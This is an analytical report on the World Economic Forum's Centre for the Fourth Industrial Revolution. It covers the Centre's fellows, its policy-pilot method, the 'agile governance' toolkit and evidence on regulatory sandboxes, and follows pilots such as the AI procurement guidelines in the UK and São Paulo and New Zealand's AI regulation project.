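# The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution: co-designed policy pilots and "agile governance"

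## How the Centre works: seconded fellows and a four-phase method

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss-based non-profit foundation, best known for its annual January meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Klaus Schwab, a business professor at the University of Geneva, founded it in 1971 as a gathering for European executives, and its members are still large corporations, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. The Forum cannot pass laws or bind governments, but its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (the Centre, or C4IR) tries to shape regulation by drafting policies for new technologies with governments and companies, then looking for governments willing to try them.

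"Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for simultaneous advances in digital, biological and physical technologies. Farr, an official at New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, lists the first three revolutions as mechanised production, mass production and the internet. The encyclopedia entry *Fourth Industrial Revolution* traces the phrase to scientists working on a technology strategy for the German government. Schwab later brought it to a wider public in a 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs*, then made it the theme of the 2016 Davos meeting.

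The Forum announced the Centre on 10 October 2016 in *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016). The announcement listed technologies that the Centre would take up, including artificial intelligence, precision medicine, blockchain (a ledger that many parties keep jointly), civilian drones and autonomous vehicles, but named no partner government. Murat Sönmez, the Forum's chief business officer and a 25-year Silicon Valley veteran, was to run the Centre. He explained its purpose to Reuters by saying that many rules predated the internet and that policy-makers "don't know what to do" (*World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center*, Fortune, 2016).

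Sönmez planned for about ten projects and 50 to 60 people by the end of 2017. Roughly half would be full-time staff, and the rest would be fellows and others from industry, academia and government. Lashinsky (2016) gave similar numbers and reported that the fellows would come from "the local community" and that Sönmez liked to call the Forum a "do tank". The Centre opened in March 2017 in San Francisco's Presidio, a former army base.

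### Fellows and members

A fellow is someone whom a government, company, university or civil-society group sends to work on the Centre's projects, full-time or part-time. The original idea was to recruit locally, but by January 2018 the Forum was comparing government fellows to diplomatic postings. The government appoints the fellow, who then joins a particular project team, as Workplace Insight reported in *World Economic Forum announces expanded global network to shape policy* (2018). When Brazil and Denmark joined that June, each agreed to send one person to the team working on the internet of things (everyday and industrial devices that exchange data over a network). Postings last 12 to 18 months, according to Blackman (2019) in *World Economic Forum's new Industry 4.0 policy bureau puts focus on AI*.

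Fellows do much the same work as the Forum's own employees on these teams. They help design the Centre's frameworks (guidelines, toolkits or model rules for others to apply) and put them into use. A government fellow presumably also has to persuade a ministry at home to run the trial.

Who pays the fellows is clear only for some academics. McGill University's *2020-21 Resident Fellowships for Pre-Tenure Faculty* (2020) offered to send two of the university's staff to San Francisco for 9 to 12 months on full academic salary, plus relocation costs. A separate scheme, named after André Hoffmann, takes five postgraduates a year for two years each, the first at the Centre and the second at their own institution. The Forum's membership announcements of 2018 and 2019 give no pay terms for fellows from governments or companies. The comparison with diplomats suggests that the sender pays, and if so,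 a large company can afford a place on a project team far more easily than a small charity.

A government that joins also commits to piloting the Centre's frameworks, which means running a short, limited trial of them in its own jurisdiction. It can drop a framework after the pilot. Adopting the framework is a separate decision to put its substance into law, regulation or standing guidance. But the government commits to the pilot when it joins, and the framework may not exist yet.

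Membership grew quickly. The table compares the January 2018 figures with those in two later announcements, *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) and one the World Economic Forum (2019) made at Davos seven months later.

| | Companies | Governments and other public bodies named | UN bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 38 | 5 | none named |
| June 2018 | 61 | 9 | none named |
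| January 2019 | more than 80 | 22 | 3 |

Companies outnumbered public bodies by more than seven to one at the start of 2018 and by a little under four to one a year later. The count of public bodies includes a development bank, the City of San Francisco, two Indian states and the association of US state governors. The Forum's headline in January 2019 was that five G7 nations had joined, including the United States and France, but its list of governmental partners contains no French body, and the only American ones are San Francisco and the governors' association.

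### The four phases

A Forum brochure from December 2018 divides a project into four phases: opportunity mapping, framework development, prototype-test-iterate, and scale-up. The actual history was less tidy. *Why WEF is working with NGOs on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Cheney, 2019) recalls that the Forum had announced eleven months before the brochure that Rwanda would be the first country to adopt performance-based rules for all drones. The brochure therefore at least partly describes what the Centre was already doing. The Centre's projects show roughly what each phase involves.

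**Opportunity mapping** is the search for a gap between a technology and the rules that apply to it. It draws mostly on the knowledge of regulators, companies and specialists. In January 2018 the Forum set up councils on artificial intelligence, blockchain and the internet of things to identify such gaps and to give the projects "strategic guidance". The councils advise, but the choice of project seems to rest with the Forum's managers and whichever partner will assign someone to it. The phase should end with a defined problem and a government that wants it solved.

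At this stage, the Centre risks choosing problems to suit its technologies. It had its list of technologies from the first day, and a ministry with a more urgent problem that involves neither drones nor blockchain has little to gain from working with it. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister and one of the Centre's closest partners, complained to Cheney of a "disconnect" between African priorities and where the money goes. She was talking about donors in general, but the same could happen at the Centre.

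During framework development, a project team of staff and fellows writes a draft and outsiders comment on it. The outsiders vary widely between projects. In *More than 20 Governance Protocols Created or Piloted to Accelerate Impact* (2020), the Forum reported that over 100 companies had given feedback on a toolkit about AI for company boards, while more than 45 central banks had worked on one about central bank digital currencies. The team presumably decides which comments to accept. A draft can fail by being so general that nobody could violate it, or by fitting the needs of those who had time to comment.

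The trial comes next, and the decision passes to the government or company that runs it. The prototype phase is supposed to produce a better text, and sometimes it has. The Brazilian centre published a second version of the Centre's toolkit for government purchasing of AI after trials in the São Paulo subway and the city's Clinical Hospital, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022). Other trials were larger. By January 2020, 130 Brazilian manufacturers were testing a scheme to help small firms adopt industrial sensors and connected machinery, and the Forum expected 2,000 more to join by 2021.

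A pilot of this kind can fail without anybody noticing, because almost any trial that reaches its end will look like a success if the organisers have not decided in advance what would count as a bad result. In 2020 the Forum also counted frameworks "created or piloted" as a single total, which did not separate documents that no government had tried from those that had been used for a year.

Scale-up means getting other governments and companies to adopt the framework. The Centre can recommend and introduce it, but each new jurisdiction decides for itself. The Centre's councils were meant to help as "early adopters and ambassadors", and so were the national centres. The Brazilian manufacturing scheme spread to Colombia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, all of which had a centre in the network. This suggests the method spreads best where a local office is already responsible for bringing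 it in. Elsewhere it depends on an official who believes in the project, and a posting of 12 to 18 months may well end before a legislature considers the subject.

### Forum-led and affiliate centres

The Forum opened its first centre outside the United States in Tokyo in July 2018. *Japan to Take Lead in Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) describes the centre as managed by the Forum with Japan's economy ministry and a think tank, the Asia Pacific Initiative. Centres in India and China later opened on the Forum-led model, though China's was missing from the network's list by 2022.

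An affiliate centre belongs to its local host. The Forum wrote in 2020 that host governments operate the affiliates, but by 2022 it said more loosely that national "public and/or private entities" co-host and co-finance them. The later wording is closer to the facts. In Turkey, the ministry of industry set up the affiliate with MESS, the employers' association of the metal industries. Medellín's mayor's office founded the Colombian affiliate, according to the Forum's page on the *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Medellín*, although the city's investment agency, ACI Medellín, expected a team to set it up "under the direction of the WEF".

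The distinction between affiliate and Forum-led centres is less clear in practice than on paper. In January 2018 the Forum called the planned centres in India and Japan affiliates, but it later classed both as Forum-led. Firstpost reported that Reliance Industries, one of India's largest companies, had announced it would set up the Mumbai centre with the Forum. By 2022 the Forum named the Indian government as its co-host and did not mention Reliance.

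The difference affects both funding and control over the text. Affiliates let the network grow largely with other people's money, and a host that pays will want a say in what its centre works on. San Francisco remained a Forum entity, but its role as "catalyst, curator and coordinator" for the other centres is much weaker than a head office's. The Forum now calls the network one of "independent centres", and the newest hosts include a London university and the organisation behind a Paris technology event. A success reported by an affiliate may therefore owe very little to a framework from San Francisco.

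### Companies at the drafting table

The obvious objection is that companies are helping to write rules for markets in which they sell. Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official, makes this objection to multistakeholder bodies in general in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018). He argues that whoever convenes the body chooses who counts as a stakeholder, that no electorate can remove the people chosen, and that companies that used to lobby the rule-makers now sit among them.

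Several of the Centre's corporate ties fit this argument. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was on the Forum's board of trustees and spoke at the Centre's launch in 2016. In 2018 Salesforce, which sells software that stores other firms' customer data, was one of the Tokyo centre's six founding partners, all of them companies. Data policy was one of that centre's first three subjects. Visa joined the network in January 2019, in the same week that Viet Nam signed up to develop policy on mobile payments. AirMap, which sold software for managing drone traffic, also joined that week, while the network was promoting its drone rules across Africa and Asia. These ties don't show that Visa or AirMap wrote any policy, but companies did help draft the Centre's guidelines on how governments should buy AI.

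The Forum argues that the alternative is worse. Governments are operating in the "too late zone", Sönmez said in the 2019 announcement, and the people who understand a new technology mostly work for the firms that build it. The Centre also only offers its frameworks for "policy-makers, legislators and regulators" to adopt, so a public authority makes the final decision.

The first half of this is hard to dispute, because a drone regulation that no drone operator had read in draft would probably be a bad one. The second half is weaker. If ministries come to the Centre because they lack the expertise to write the rules, they will often lack the expertise to spot a clause that suits one vendor. Government fellows are the best safeguard, since a year or more inside the project team should teach an official where the draft came from, but one fellow per government may not be enough.

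Expertise also doesn't explain why civil society has so small a presence. The Forum listed NGOs among the Centre's intended participants in 2016, but none of the dozens of partners it named in January 2019 was an independent campaigning or consumer group. The nearest were three UN bodies: UNICEF, the human rights office and the World Food Programme. The Forum reported that in 2022 the network had a combined staff of 200, including more than 50 fellows "from government, business and academia". The same report includes civil society among the 250 or so leaders and representatives whom the Centre engages through its discussion platforms.

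Consultation of that sort can be serious. The Forum and the New Zealand government held a workshop in Wellington on regulating AI that included civil society and Māori participants. Farr describes them as helping to identify pilot projects as well as giving their views. Still, a day's workshop involves participants less than a year on the drafting team would.

Silvia Magnoni, then the Forum's head of civil society communities, conceded part of the point, telling Cheney that policy discussions on new technology did not engage civil society organisations as much as they could or should. The Forum had just launched a three-year programme for them, with more than 25 member organisations. Mark Viso, the head of Pact, one of the charities behind the programme, said it would succeed if NGOs set aside time and money to explore new technologies, hired different people and found new business models,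 but he did not mention a larger role for them in writing the rules.

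## What agile governance means in the papers of 2018 and 2020

The Centre's practice of testing and revising drafts comes from software development. In 2001 a group of programmers published the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, which argued that teams should release working software early and change it as users respond, rather than build to a complete specification written in advance. The Forum uses "agile governance" to mean making policy in a similar way, with governments continually revising a policy and sharing the work with companies and other parties.

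### From software to policymaking

A Forum council on the future of software and society proposed the transfer in 2015, in *A Call for Agile Governance Principles*. Mergenthale, Landale and Guthrie, in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, quote the council's four values:

- outcomes over rules
- responding to change over following a plan
- participation over control
- self-organization over centralization

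The line about responding to change comes word for word from the programmers' manifesto, but the council wrote the others for government. Under "outcomes over rules", a road-safety agency would judge itself by the number of injuries and give less weight to whether every firm had met every requirement. "Participation over control" brings people outside government into the drafting, and "self-organization over centralization" lets an industry or a locality work out its own arrangements. The council also wanted governments to change policy in small steps and measure the effect of each.

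Most people would want a ministry to check whether a rule works and change it if it doesn't. Self-organisation is harder to apply to regulation. A software team that organises itself bears the consequences, but an industry that sets its own safety rules passes much of the risk to customers and passers-by. Victoria Espinel, who chaired the council, was the head of BSA, a trade association for software companies, whose members had an obvious interest in self-organisation.

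The Forum's white paper *Agile Governance*, launched in January 2018, defines the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and adds that policy development is no longer a job for governments alone. Mergenthale and colleagues quote another sentence from the paper, which describes a continual readiness to navigate change and learn from it while contributing to "actual or perceived end-user value".

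The four adjectives don't rule much out, since no ministry would call its own policies rigid or unsustainable. The substantive parts are continual revision and sharing the work with outsiders. "End-user value" is a software term that fits law badly, because people can't opt out of a regulation the way they can delete an app they dislike. Under this wording, a rule would also count as a success if people merely believed it was protecting them.

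LATR Lab's white paper, *Agile Governance*, lists more concrete tools, including policy labs, regulatory sandboxes, crowdsourced policymaking, data sharing between government and business, and industry self-regulation. A policy lab is a small government unit that designs policies experimentally, often with the citizens who will live under them. *How governance is changing in the 4IR* (Elmi and Davis, 2018) gives Denmark's MindLab, founded in 2002, as an early example. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Elmi and Davis's example is Sweden's policy for testing self-driving vehicles in Gothenburg. Governments were already using these tools, so the Forum was mostly grouping existing practices under one name.

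Broekaert and Espinel (2018), in *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?*, took self-regulation further. They suggested that where several private bodies write standards for the same new technology, governments could act as "super-regulators". Governments would set public targets, authorise these bodies to write the standards, and judge them by how well they meet the targets. This works only if the government can measure for itself whether the targets are met, and a government that can't keep up with the technology may not be able to.

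Schaake and Witter (2019) still described the approach as "in its infancy" in *How leaders can use 'agile governance' to drive tech and win trust*. They co-chaired the Forum's council on agile governance and announced that a toolkit would follow.

### The toolkit for regulators

The World Economic Forum published the toolkit, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, in December 2020. Its lead authors were Stephen Almond, a fellow at the Centre, and Kris Broekaert, the Forum employee who had written about super-regulators with Espinel. The UK government collaborated on the project. The toolkit is narrower than the white paper, since it deals only with the rules that governments set for businesses, but it gives officials much more practical guidance.

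The toolkit starts from three problems. As an example that is not from the toolkit, suppose a company wants to run knee-high delivery robots on a city's pavements. The pacing problem is that under the traffic code, anything with a motor belongs on the road, and changing the code will take longer than building the robot. The coordination problem is that the transport ministry, the product-safety agency, the privacy regulator and the city council each have authority over part of the business. The responsibility problem is that if a robot trips a pedestrian, the blame might lie with the manufacturer, the software supplier, the shop that hired the robot or the person monitoring it remotely. The toolkit offers seven approaches to cases like this.

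*Anticipatory regulation* means looking for new products before they reach the market. Officials identify innovations that existing rules will obstruct or fail to control, ask innovators, academics and civil society what they have missed, and rank the results. They may also write future scenarios and check present policy against each. For the robot, this could mean talking to disability groups two years before the first application arrives. Timing is difficult because a rule written too early rests on a poor understanding of the machine and may block a useful service, while a late one leaves pedestrians unprotected. The World Economic Forum suggests starting with guidance and voluntary standards and legislating once the technology matures. It also concedes that regulators can't easily tell how much to spend on foresight, because there is little data on what it achieves.

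*Outcome-focused regulation* sets the result and leaves the method to the company. Rwanda's drone rules, for example, set acceptable levels of risk. A similar rule for pavement robots might require that they never force a wheelchair user off the kerb, whereas an older, prescriptive rule would fix their width and top speed. The company could then comply by fitting better sensors instead of making the robot smaller. But a small company may not know what would satisfy the regulator, and the regulator may struggle to check compliance. The Forum therefore prefers prescriptive rules where conditions change slowly and every firm should do the same thing.

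When a legislature insists on fixed rules for a fast-moving product, it can add a clause that permits temporary exemptions, or a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The case for sunset clauses is that governments rarely revisit old rules. The toolkit cites an analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 67% of the current sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations had never been edited.

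In *experimental regulation*, a regulator advises innovators, supervises a real-world test, or runs a competition with regulatory help as part of the prize. The World Economic Forum avoids calling the tests sandboxes, because some countries use that word for advice services. The Forum's closest example to the robot is San Francisco's trial of shared electric scooters. The city's transport agency reviewed 12 applications, chose two companies, set a maximum of 625 scooters for the first six months, and let the cap rise to 2,500 if they met its criteria. It then gave permits to four companies, with conditions on parking and complaints that drew on the trial. A regulator could test the robot in a similar way in one district, with 20 machines, a walking-pace speed limit and a duty to report every collision. But such tests take a lot of staff time, and only a few companies can join, so the regulator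 helps some competitors and not others.

*Data-driven regulation* includes publishing rules as software code, so that a robot could download the day's closed streets and avoid them automatically. A speed limit is easy to write as code, but an instruction to give way to anyone who looks unsteady is hard. Data-driven regulation also includes using data to decide whom to inspect, so that a company is inspected if its robots brake suddenly far more often than its rivals' do. The Forum warns that poor data can lead regulators to target businesses unfairly. A company that reported its near misses honestly could easily attract more inspections than one that hid them.

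Under *self-regulation and co-regulation*, an industry writes some or all of its own rules, and the state's role ranges from none to full legal backing. Robot makers, for example, might agree on a common warning sound and on who gives way at a narrow point. The World Economic Forum gives the example of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft, which agreed with the European Commission to respond to most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Companies know their own products better than officials do and can update a code faster than a parliament can amend a statute. But they can also write the code to keep out new competitors, and the public will find the code harder to scrutinise. The toolkit's remedies are outside oversight, monitoring and, where a company's interests differ from the public's, a credible threat of legislation.

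*Joined-up regulation* means coordination within one country. The robot company would file a single application, and the ministry, the privacy regulator and the city would answer it together. Denmark's business authority similarly collects answers from several ministries for firms with new business models. The Forum admits that too much coordination slows everything down, and that differences between cities are useful because one city can learn from another's mistakes.

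*International cooperation* extends the same idea across borders. A robot that had passed a safety test in Copenhagen might enter Singapore without repeating it. In return, each country gives up some freedom to write its own rules, which matters if a city with unusually narrow pavements may need different ones. The World Economic Forum regrets that many international organisations routinely fail to consult the public or evaluate their own rules, so moving a decision to international bodies may make it less open.

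### Evidence on sandboxes and other experiments

The World Economic Forum concedes in the toolkit that, in many cases, the evidence of these techniques' impact is too thin to justify a firm recommendation. It blames the novelty of regulatory experiments and, in some cases, regulators who did not evaluate them properly. The toolkit's conclusion nonetheless describes the techniques as "rapidly becoming an essential part of the regulatory toolkit", which may well be true of their spread but doesn't show that they work.

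Some of the most encouraging figures come from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. According to the UK Government's *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), 90% of firms in the first year moved towards a wider launch, and 40% received investment during or after their tests. The sandbox had more than three times as many applications as places, so the regulator presumably picked promising firms, many of which might have done well anyway. A fairer test would compare them with applicants that narrowly missed a place. Both figures also measure the companies' success and don't show whether customers were any safer.

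According to the British paper, more than 20 countries had copied the sandbox. By 2025 the count was over 50 jurisdictions, Ommundsen writes in the Forum article *How a new platform is future-proofing governance for the intelligent age*. Ommundsen also writes that sandboxes "prove that innovation and safety can work together", though the number of jurisdictions using them can't prove this.

Later work has looked at how governments run their experiments. APEC's *Project Report on Adopting Agile Regulatory Governance to Foster Innovation* (2026) surveyed practices among the association's Pacific Rim member economies and found gaps in foresight, coordination and post-implementation review. The gap in review is probably the most serious, because a government that relaxes its rules for a trial and never studies the result takes a risk without finding out whether the change worked. The OECD, an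 organisation of mostly rich democracies, is more hopeful. Its policy paper *Regulatory experimentation* argues that experiments can help governments learn and make better-informed policy, and discusses the governance they require. That is a reasonable case for trying them carefully, but it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence that the Forum described in 2020.

### Objections and the defenders' answers

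Companies and citizens usually want to know in advance what the law requires, and agile regulation makes this harder. A robot maker can check a 60-centimetre width limit with a tape measure, but it can't be sure that its machine will never force a wheelchair user off the kerb. If the regulator keeps revising the standard, a robot that complied last year may break the rules this year. Defenders reply that goals last longer than specifications. The UK Government argued in 2019 that long-term goals make regulation more stable and predictable for business, and that guidance and industry standards can supply the detail. This is a good answer for a large company with lawyers, but many smaller ones will treat the guidance as if it were the rule. The World Economic Forum accepts that guidance often goes through less rigorous checks than regulation, and that outdated guidance can accumulate.

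Accountability is a harder problem, because when an official and a company settle the terms of a trial, the pedestrians who will share the pavement have no say. Nor can they vote out an industry body that writes a code. Mergenthale and colleagues, writing for the Forum, acknowledge that technology companies "do not have a political mandate". Defenders answer with procedures: open applications, consultation at the main stages, published safeguards and results, and a time limit on every exemption. San Francisco's scooter trial suggests that this can work, since the elected Board of Supervisors passed legislation for it before the transport agency ran it. Sunset clauses may even improve accountability by making lawmakers reconsider a rule. But all of this depends on regulators following the procedures, and APEC found them falling short in areas including review after the event.

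Another risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Agile methods bring the two sides together for months at a time, and officials who helped design a trial will want it to succeed. The toolkit quotes Doug Gurr, then head of Amazon UK, approving of regulators "looking over our shoulder every step of the way" and developing the rules alongside the technology. His approval suggests that Amazon did not feel threatened by the arrangement.

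Defenders argue, as they do for the Centre's own drafting, that officials need the companies' technical knowledge. The World Economic Forum would keep enforcement staff separate from those running the trial, admit every firm that meets published criteria, and share the lessons with competitors. These rules are sensible, but keeping the two groups separate requires enough staff. Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post pandemic world* restates the toolkit's seven approaches and warns that many regulators lack the capacity or capability to respond to technological change. An agency with three people who understand robots can't easily put two of them on a trial and still enforce the rules independently. Regulatory capture therefore seems the strongest of these objections, particularly as companies may already have helped to draft the framework on trial.

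### Where the idea went

Some of the best-documented influence runs from the British government to the Forum. In its 2019 paper the UK Government announced a partnership with the Centre to showcase British sandboxes, testbeds and labs and "promote their adoption across the globe". Eighteen months later, the toolkit reused three of that paper's survey figures, including the finding that only 29% of businesses thought regulation helped them bring new products to market efficiently. It also repeated several passages almost word for word. By 2020 Witter and Samant were co-chairing the Forum's agile governance council, and one of them was a serving director-general of the UK's business department.

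The Agile Nations Charter came out of the same partnership. Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK endorsed it in November 2020 at a panel that the Forum and the OECD convened, according to the UK Government's *Agile Nations Charter*. The World Economic Forum's *Nations Sign First Agreement to Unlock Potential of Emerging Tech* (2020) presented the charter alongside the toolkit and reported that companies including Facebook, IBM, Siemens and Volvo welcomed it. The charter's opening sentence, about technological breakthroughs "heralding a Fourth Industrial Revolution", is nearly the same as the toolkit's and similar to one in the British paper of 2019.

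The Forum's part in the charter is therefore well documented, but it was a supporting one. The UK Government's *Agile Nations* (2022) describes the network as a British initiative supported by the Forum, and the Government of Canada's *Agile Nations* lists the Forum as an observer. The charter records an "understanding" between ministries and agencies to cooperate, which is much weaker than a commitment to pass a particular rule. The members had developed ten projects by October 2021, according to the UK Government's *Agile Nations Work Programme plan 2021 to 2022* (2021), but these were only beginning when Britain reported on progress in March 2022.

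It is clearer that the Forum and the OECD worked together than that either influenced the other. The OECD's *Agile Nations* describes joint work with the Forum during 2020, while the OECD was drafting its own principles for regulating innovation. In 2021 the OECD issued its Recommendation for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation. Some ideas must have passed between the two, but the toolkit draws on older OECD guidance about consultation and impact assessment, and the British government was working with the OECD separately.

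Elsewhere the link may only be shared vocabulary, since a government can run a sandbox and call it agile without having read anything by the Forum. APEC's 2026 report uses the OECD's phrase "agile regulatory governance" in its title, and the sandboxes it covers go back to one that a British financial regulator opened two years before the Forum's white paper.

Ommundsen presents the Global Regulatory Innovation Platform, which the Forum launched in 2025 with the UAE's General Secretariat of the Cabinet, as a continuation of the 2018 white paper. Ommundsen says it will help design and test regulatory tools, publish case studies and let governments learn from one another. The UAE was a founding member of Agile Nations and later its chair, and the toolkit had featured its scheme for licensing trials of new products. Like Britain in 2019, it came to the Forum with its own model to promote. Ommundsen's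 plan lists activities but no measure of success, so the platform could easily go unevaluated, a failing the Forum had criticised in regulators five years earlier.

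## Three pilots followed from design to outcome

Three of the Centre's early projects ended differently. Britain turned the guidelines on buying AI into official guidance, and the government still refers officials to them. New Zealand's project on regulating AI stopped before it produced a framework to adopt. Rwanda put new drone rules into force, but the country's best-known drone service was already flying.

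### Buying AI in Britain, the Gulf and São Paulo

AI is harder for a public body to specify and check than office chairs, because the buyer may not understand how the product reaches its answers and the quality often depends on data that the buyer has to supply. A mistake can also deprive somebody of a benefit payment or a visa. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) offers guidelines for officials who lack experience with such purchases. It also has the more ambitious aim of influencing what companies build, through the conditions that governments can set as large customers.

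Fellows from the UK Government's Office for AI, Salesforce and the consultancy Deloitte worked on the guidelines with the Forum's staff. Splunk, a data-analysis software company, convened workshops with officials, academics, civil society and businesses. Three of these four outside organisations sell technology or advice to governments, but the guidelines don't obviously favour them. The advice to approach suppliers early and let them propose solutions gives vendors more room. Under the guidelines, buyers should also stay open to solutions without AI and avoid dependence on one supplier, and a vendor writing in its own interest would be unlikely to include either point.

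The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) came out of the same project and condenses the advice into ten considerations. Suppose a benefits office wants software that flags possibly fraudulent claims. It should first assemble a team that understands benefits, data, ethics and contracts, because a purchasing officer working alone might not notice that the records come from years when inspectors concentrated on one neighbourhood. The team should then check whether usable data exist and, if they don't, stop discussing an AI purchase.

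Next, the office assesses the system's likely impact. It records the public benefit, the effects on claimants, possible bias, the cost over the system's whole life and the points at which it could still cancel. It has to repeat the assessment later, because it can't fully assess the impact until it knows which system it will buy. The tender describes the problem and leaves the technical solution to the bidders. The office scores bids partly on how each supplier would deal with bias and whether the office's own staff could interpret the results. The contract should cover training, support and repeated testing, since some faults appear only when the system handles real claims.

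How thoroughly a buyer should do all this depends on the risk. The World Economic Forum considers spam filters low risk and AI in policing or social services high risk. Fraud detection becomes risky when the data are poor or the software singles out vulnerable groups, and a false alarm can be expensive for the person accused. For finer distinctions, the toolkit refers to Canada's directive on automated decisions, which sets four levels of impact, from brief and reversible to permanent.

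#### The pilots

The Forum's accounts of where governments piloted the guidelines are hard to reconcile. In July 2019 Bahrain agreed to join the UK in piloting them, according to *UK and Bahrain pilot AI procurement guidelines across government* (Alsop, 2019). The following January the Forum described them as "already piloted" in the UK, the UAE and Bahrain. Yet its June 2020 toolkit listed the UK and the UAE among future pilots. *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (World Economic Forum, 2022), a review of the toolkit in use, placed pilots in the UK, Bahrain, the UAE and India after the toolkit was published. Perhaps the earlier pilots used drafts and the later ones used the finished text.

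The British participants included teams from the Food Standards Agency and the business department, according to the World Economic Forum's *Pilot* page on the UK. The Forum's statements identify no purchase that Bahrain or the UAE made under the guidelines, so "piloted" could mean anything from a full tender to a workshop.

The two trials in São Paulo, which the Brazilian centre ran in 2021, have a much better record. The city's metro wanted to find damaged track sooner. Over four years, track failures had caused 1,840 minutes (about 31 hours) of disruption and affected roughly 460,000 passengers. The metro planned to monitor the rails with cameras on trains and other sensors, and to use software to help engineers decide where to send repair crews. It chose an *encomenda tecnológica*, a Brazilian procedure for commissioning a product whose development may fail for technical reasons. The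 Brazilian centre also adapted Canada's algorithmic impact assessment to local law, and the metro published the result with its call for proposals. The World Economic Forum calls it the first such assessment in Brazil.

This was a sensible place to start, but an easy one, because a camera that monitors rails is unlikely to discriminate against anyone. The trial usefully showed that a Brazilian public company could fit an impact assessment into a tender, but it provided much less evidence about whether the assessment would catch a harmful system. The monitoring system was also still a plan when the review came out.

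The Hospital das Clínicas, Brazil's largest health complex, was at an earlier stage. It had more than 60 IT systems and wanted to combine their data for care, teaching and research. During the pilot it worked on connecting the systems, trained staff and created new departments, including an AI laboratory. Its shared data store was unfinished in 2022 but had already helped train a model that supports diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. This work may well have helped the hospital more than buying an AI product would have. But it was mostly preparation for AI, so it tested the guidelines' advice on data and accountability but little of their advice on buying.

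#### What the 2022 review found

Many public bodies lack usable data and the staff to work with it, a problem the original guidelines covered only briefly. The World Economic Forum reported that Brazilian municipalities were much less likely to adopt AI than the state and federal governments. Procurement law was another obstacle, because in most countries an official who chooses an innovative procedure has to explain why the normal one won't do, so cautious officials don't choose it. Local officials and companies also wanted a version of the guidelines that followed Brazilian law, so the Brazilian centre worked with a group of them to write one.

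Procurement guidelines also don't cover AI that governments build for themselves. The review cites 2020 figures from the campaign group Transparência Brasil, which found that public bodies had developed at least 33 of their 44 AI tools in-house. Another five came from non-commercial partnerships with universities and research institutes, leaving at most six from commercial contractors. Purchasing rules could therefore have made few of these tools safer in 2020, though the commercial share has probably risen since, because departments can now rent a general-purpose model instead of building one. The review sensibly recommends impact assessments for in-house systems too.

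The World Economic Forum hoped that government purchasing would push the market towards ethical AI, but conceded that it needed more evidence for this. It proposed measures for future pilots, including the number of workshops, media reports and guidelines applied in a tender. None of the measures covers whether the AI worked or treated people fairly. The review also wasn't independent. One of its two lead authors was a fellow from the São Paulo state attorney-general's office, and the other led AI projects at the Brazilian centre.

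#### What remains in force

The British guidelines are still current. The UK Government's AI Playbook, a handbook for officials dated February 2025, lists them first among the existing guidance on buying AI, and still did in August 2026. The *AI Buyers Guidance* from the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, also refers buyers to them. *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, a government policy note of 2025, tells commercial teams to take note of them. The note's 2024 version, *PPN 0224 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, describes the guidelines as joint guidance by the Cabinet Office, the Office for AI and the Forum.

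This is a mild form of adoption. The UK Government expects central departments to follow its general digital purchasing handbook or explain why they haven't, but it asks officials only to familiarise themselves with the AI guidelines and take steps to align with best practice. The guidelines are also becoming dated. They mainly cover machine-learning systems that a department builds or buys for a particular job, whereas departments now often pay for continuing access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers and may change during the contract.

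For *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, examined 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy, including the guidelines. It concluded that English local authorities had no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents contained 14 terms related to fairness, some much better defined than others. The institute also noted that the guidelines describe AI as improving with experience but don't explicitly warn that its outputs may change or that its uses may spread beyond the original purpose. A buyer who missed these risks could easily sign a contract that covers neither. However, the government wrote the guidelines for central departments and made them optional for councils.

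In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, the procurement law specialist Sanchez-Graells also calls the guidelines limited. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarises a more basic objection from another of Sanchez-Graells's articles. Purchasing staff normally act for the department that wants the product. Under guidance of this kind, they are expected to restrain that department, even though they may work in the same organisation and answer to the same managers. This seems the most serious criticism, because better wording would not solve it. But it is an argument about incentives, and the institute only reviewed texts, so neither measures how often buyers follow the guidelines. The government could find out by sampling its own AI contracts.

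### Regulating AI in New Zealand

New Zealand had no AI strategy in 2019, and its government wanted advice on whether and how to regulate the technology. The World Economic Forum's *Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI* (2020) estimates that existing New Zealand law covered about 80% of AI issues. The figure is hard to interpret without an agreed list of issues, but it suggests that the country already had some relevant law. The paper focuses more on public trust, since people can't easily accept or challenge a government system that nobody has explained.

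The government sent a fellow to the Centre in 2019. The Wellington workshop followed in October, and a second workshop, with an international group, was held in San Francisco in January 2020. The plan was to finish the design by June 2020, test it in the second half of the year and promote it to other countries from January 2021. This schedule was very fast, given that the government had not yet settled its own position on the subject.

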